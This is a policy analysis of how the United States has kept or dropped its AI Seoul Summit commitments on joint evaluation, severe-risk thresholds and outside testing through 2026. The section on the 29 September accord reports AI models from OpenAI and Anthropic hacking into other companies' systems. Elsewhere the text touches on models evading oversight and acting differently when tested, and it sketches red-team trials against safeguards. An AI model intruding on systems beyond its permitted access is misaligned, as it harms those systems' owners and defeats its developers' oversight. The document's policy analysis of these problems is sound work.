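After San Diego, the members published the points they agreed on in the UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, along with questions they could not settle. They agreed that testers should decide what an evaluation is for before running it, report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, state their uncertainty, and check transcripts for faults. Testers should also consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures, which is almost exactly what the ministers had recognized in paragraph 1.6. One unsettled question was whether evaluators should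 begin with a "risk model", a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. Without one, an institute can report that a model scored 80% on a test but not how worried a government should be. NIST published its own notice of the points of agreement, so the American institute was willing to be publicly associated with the Network's work.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best practice document. It is for external evaluators, and the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes four parts:

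- how to define the purpose of an evaluation and choose suitable benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks;
- how to make evaluations comparable, both in the settings used to run the model and in the scoring of its answers;
- how to improve "capability elicitation", the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that the test does not underestimate it;
- how to run an evaluation and keep track of it, including what to log and how to fix common faults.

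The advice on comparability addresses a problem the testers ran into when they tested Llama in 2024. The document is the clearest product of the Seoul pledge on testing guidelines, although Britain coordinated it and it covers evaluation in general, not only safety.

The American contribution was substantial but indirect, as the document builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a guide from the US institute's parent agency. The document adds specific advice for outside evaluators. The US institute published no companion paper for the meeting, but three others did. Singapore's paper covers testing whole AI systems and not just the models inside them, France's covers what to test first when time and money are short, and Canada's covers what evaluators should disclose. The Canadian paper recommends openness about aims and methods but "selective disclosure" of sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical,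 biological or cyber threats. This gives the ministers' phrase "as appropriate" a more definite meaning than it had in 2024.

### Work between pairs of institutes

The Trump administration has been more comfortable with bilateral agreements. In September and October 2025 it signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea. Each non-binding deal provided for CAISI to work with the partner's AI institute, including on standards and on best practices for measuring AI models. The United States suspended the British deal in December 2025 during a trade dispute, but CAISI and the British institute were testing a model together in July 2026.

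That model was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Within days, the institutes examined its cyber capabilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot was then about to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it independently. The British institute reported that Kimi K3 trailed leading American models.

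This evaluation was more serious than the 2024 pilot, because it measured a capability that could do severe damage and produced results quickly enough for governments to use. It also fit Lutnick's instructions, which listed both cyber risks and adversaries' AI among CAISI's tasks. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that the institutes still cooperate, but weaker evidence that they would cooperate on subjects that interest the US government less.

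Britain has been building other partnerships. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In October, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier AI risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

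These partners still depend on American companies for access to the most capable models. In September, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Ross Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so OpenAI at least had not permanently excluded it. Paragraph 1.6 does not help in such a case because it covers sharing between governments and sets no obligations for companies.

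### A new label or less substance?

The claim that only the label changed has the most support in technical guidance. The US institute kept writing it, the Network built on NIST's work, and the members produced the kind of guideline the ministers had planned. Judged by what governments did, the United States has kept the parts of the pledge on technical guidance and best practices.

There is less public evidence about the sharing of evaluation datasets. Two institutes that test a model together almost have to share some tasks or results, so some exchange has probably taken place, but public documents do not show how much. Secrecy may be justified for the most dangerous material, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the institutes share material regularly or only occasionally.

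The case that cooperation lost substance rests on America's smaller role and the narrower range of subjects. In 2024 the United States chaired the Network, helped to lead its first test and promised money for shared research. In 2026 Britain coordinated the Network, and the United States was a member whose guidance others built on. Other institutes wrote the companion papers. CAISI's published priorities left out loss of human oversight, and the institute had a small budget and no settled leadership. A broader mandate would not have fixed its budget or leadership problems. But joint testing on cyber risks has become more demanding since 2024, so cooperation did not decline in every area.

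### The International AI Safety Report

The pledge in W2 fared worse. The final version of the report the ministers had been waiting for, now called the International AI Safety Report, appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The United States was among the 30 countries that backed it, although almost all the work was done under Biden.

The United States did not back the next edition, published in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, told Time magazine that the country had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The United States has let the pledge lapse but has not repudiated it, since withholding support from one edition does not amount to rejecting international reports on AI risk.

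The administration is still interested in AI risks. By November 2026, Trump had commissioned a report on them from his own Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the Associated Press article on ABC News. The council's report may well draw on the same research, but the ministers in Seoul had resolved to do this work together.

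## Thresholds for severe risk and outside testing of models

The ministers in Seoul planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and define the capabilities that could create such risks, "with the ambition" of developing proposals before the Paris summit in February 2025. They had in mind models that could help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight.

### Thresholds and red lines

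Some press reports made the pledge sound more definite than it was. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* said the work would include "collectively agreeing on risk thresholds". The ministers had not agreed on any threshold and promised only to try to develop proposals.

A red line also differs from a severe-risk threshold, because a developer may release a model above the threshold if the safeguards are good enough, but nobody may cross a red line. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, made a similar distinction in the UK government's press release. She said companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work out where risks become severe. Sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day before. Their promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently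 reduce its risks was closer to a red line than anything the governments endorsed.

### How a threshold for weapons assistance could work

In paragraph 1.2 of the AI Seoul Summit text, the ministers listed what an assessment might consider, including a model's capabilities and propensities, its safeguards and how well they resist attack, and its foreseeable misuses. They did not explain how to set a threshold, but a government could use these criteria to set one for a model's help with chemical weapons.

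Setting a threshold for severe risk would first require defining the capability. "Helps with chemical weapons" is too vague, because a chemistry textbook helps too. A testable definition needs a person, a task and a baseline. For example, the person might have basic training in chemistry but no weapons experience and no state support. The uplift is how much more likely this person is to complete the main steps of making a known agent with the model than with the internet alone.

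The government would then need to measure the uplift. Suppose 200 volunteers with this background attempt harmless tasks that require similar skills. Half use only the internet. The other half also use the model with its refusals switched off, because the Seoul threshold concerns risk without mitigations. If 10 people in the first group succeed and 35 in the second, the uplift is 25 percentage points. That estimate is above a threshold of 20 points, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 36 points, so the government must also decide whether to act on the best estimate or on the worst plausible one.

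The last step is to tie the result to safeguards, which might include filters that block dangerous answers and limits that reserve some functions for vetted users. Testers would then repeat the trial with people who try to get round these measures. If 12 out of 100 succeed, the estimated uplift has fallen to 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that reaches about 11, and the developer could release the model with its safeguards. Publishing the model's weights would still be unsafe, because users could then remove the filters.

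Success at a harmless substitute task may not carry over to the real one, and the figure of 20 points is a political choice about how much risk to accept. Evasion of oversight is harder to test because the ministers included a model's "propensity" for it as well as its capability. Testers would have to find out what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave, and it may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

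A threshold based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, avoids most of these problems. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and governments can apply the same limit without running experiments. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a dangerous model with fewer calculations, and safeguards can make a model less dangerous without changing the compute used to train it. The ministers did not include compute in their list of criteria.

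### The missed deadline

The Seoul governments had published no joint proposal for thresholds when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, and the Paris declaration contains none. The closest intergovernmental work dealt with how to assess risk. In November 2024 the members of the Network agreed on six qualities that a risk assessment should have, but not on how much risk was too much. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held a public consultation on risk thresholds in 2024, a step that comes before proposing any.

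Companies did more. By the time the summit opened, several, including Google and Meta, had published safety frameworks with their own thresholds. Developers had therefore chosen the existing thresholds themselves and could change them.

The Biden administration is mostly responsible for the American share of this failure, because it was in office for eight of the nearly nine months between the two summits. It also hosted the Network's first meeting, where it could have offered the other institutes a draft. The Trump administration had only three weeks, too little time to negotiate a technical proposal with 26 other governments. Those governments and the EU also missed the deadline, and the ministers had not assigned anyone to write a first draft.

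The pledge lapsed under Biden, but the Trump administration is responsible for what happened afterwards. It has not publicly revived the joint work in the 22 months since Paris. Kratsios's rejection of global AI governance makes a revival less likely, but a shared threshold need not be binding, and no US official has rejected the idea of one.

### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

The United States already had a domestic threshold based on compute. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, Biden required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The White House wrote in the order that safe AI required "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations".

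The limit determined which companies had to report, not which models were dangerous, and the companies could do the tests themselves. The limit was public, so other countries could have adopted it, but the EU, which also endorsed the Seoul text, set its own at a tenth of the US figure. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts by default as posing systemic risk.

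Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, and the duty to report ended with it.

AISI's testing agreements did not depend on that duty. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give AISI access to major new models before and after their release, though AISI had no power to delay a release. AISI and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both by the end of the year. These tests are the best American example of the "credible external evaluations" in paragraph 1.2, because the testers did not work for the developers and made their findings public.

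The Trump administration kept model testing as a government task. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and to assess AI systems from adversary countries. The plan also covered preparation for AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people attended a May 2026 workshop on the subject, and their discussions included harm from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions" by AI systems.

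In the same month, Google and Microsoft agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar agreement. By mid-2026 more American developers had agreed to government testing than under Biden, though the 2023 order no longer required any of them to report to the government.

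### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration went further after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model apparently able to find security flaws in the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. Trump was due to sign an order on testing on 21 May but cancelled the event, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a version of the order on 2 June.

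The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process and a voluntary framework. The process is for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer can also choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

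This threshold is closer to the Seoul pledge than Biden's was, because it depends on what a model can do. But it covers only advanced cyber capabilities, which the ministers did not single out, and omits the two dangers that they did. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent would not qualify unless it also had those cyber capabilities. Other countries cannot adopt the threshold, because it is classified. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts it with the EU AI Act, whose criteria are public. The NSA could share the threshold privately with allies, though the order provides only for sharing assessments with developers and researchers.

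The White House said in a social media post on the day of the signing that it was not overseeing all new models because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The argument is stronger against a general licensing system than against compulsory tests for a few models with dangerous cyber capabilities. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but said the administration was having to redo something it had "hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported voluntary review but told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

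### A secret framework

The framework was due by 1 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington on 4 August to review a draft, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

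It was unclear whether the administration wanted secrecy for national security, to avoid comments from outside experts, or for some other reason. The order requires protection for companies' intellectual property and safeguards against leaks by insiders, which are legitimate concerns. The government also has good reason to hide the test tasks, but it could do that and still publish the procedure, including how testers get access, how long they have and what happens if a model does badly. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether an evaluation is credible.

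The government was already reviewing models. Forlini reported that it worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. In June, the government had used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company to improve security before they became available. The Anthropic case shows that the government had other ways to hold back a model, even if participation in the framework is voluntary. These external evaluations had consequences that AISI's 2024 tests lacked, but the public learned much less about them.

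### The accord of 29 September

The second danger named in the Seoul statement drew attention in July, when OpenAI's models hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic later confirmed that its models had carried out three such intrusions. In September several AI company leaders called for slower development, and on 29 September Trump met a group of them at the White House.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They agreed to set up internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside assessments and to reviews by an independent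 committee of each company's board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it.

He argued for self-policing by telling reporters that models were very complex and that outsiders would find it hard to get into them. He also thought companies had strong reasons to behave, because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Vice President Vance also favoured working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

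The complexity of models is a reason to give outside testers good access and enough time, not a reason to do without them, and the companies had just agreed to hire some testers. The point about incentives is stronger, since a serious accident could ruin a developer. But much of the damage would fall on other people, and a company afraid of falling behind its competitors may accept more risk than they would. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that legal liability and regulation were needed to change this. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) was more sympathetic, describing the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

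At first the accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed to some:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

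The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is narrower than the ministers' concern about models that escape oversight. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

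The administration is pressing companies to hire outside auditors, which promotes the external evaluation whose role the United States recognized in paragraph 1.2. It is less certain that the evaluations will be credible, because an auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient unless someone else sets the standards or reads the full results. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they are bound by legal duties and accounting rules, and the accord provides no equivalent. The accord also lets each company write its own minimum standards, so six companies could end up with six different thresholds.

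### Unpublished results and a chemistry benchmark

The government has meanwhile become a less useful source of independent results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the US institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress had begun to ask why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute. The article compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles into walls and publishes the data. The institute may still be testing models and telling their developers what it finds, which could make the models safer, but foreign governments and the public cannot check the results.

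In October, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about "dual-use" chemistry, meaning knowledge that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Scale developed the questions with the institute under a research agreement announced in February 2025. The roughly 30 frontier models it tested answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best got about 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use.

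DualChem deals directly with one of the dangers the ministers named, and the government chose the subject. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. A score of 67% does not measure uplift, because a novice might have found the same answers online or might be unable to use them in a laboratory. A benchmark like this works better as a cheap first check, followed by a trial with human volunteers if the score is high. Scale and the institute have not publicly tied any score to a severe-risk threshold.

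The institute addressed uplift more directly in its November draft guide, on which NIST is accepting public comments until 22 February 2027. Unlike the NSA's benchmark, the guide is open to foreign institutes for comment and use. With a common method, two governments could agree that a model gives novices an uplift of 25 points, but they would still have to agree on whether that is too much. The United States has not publicly proposed a figure.
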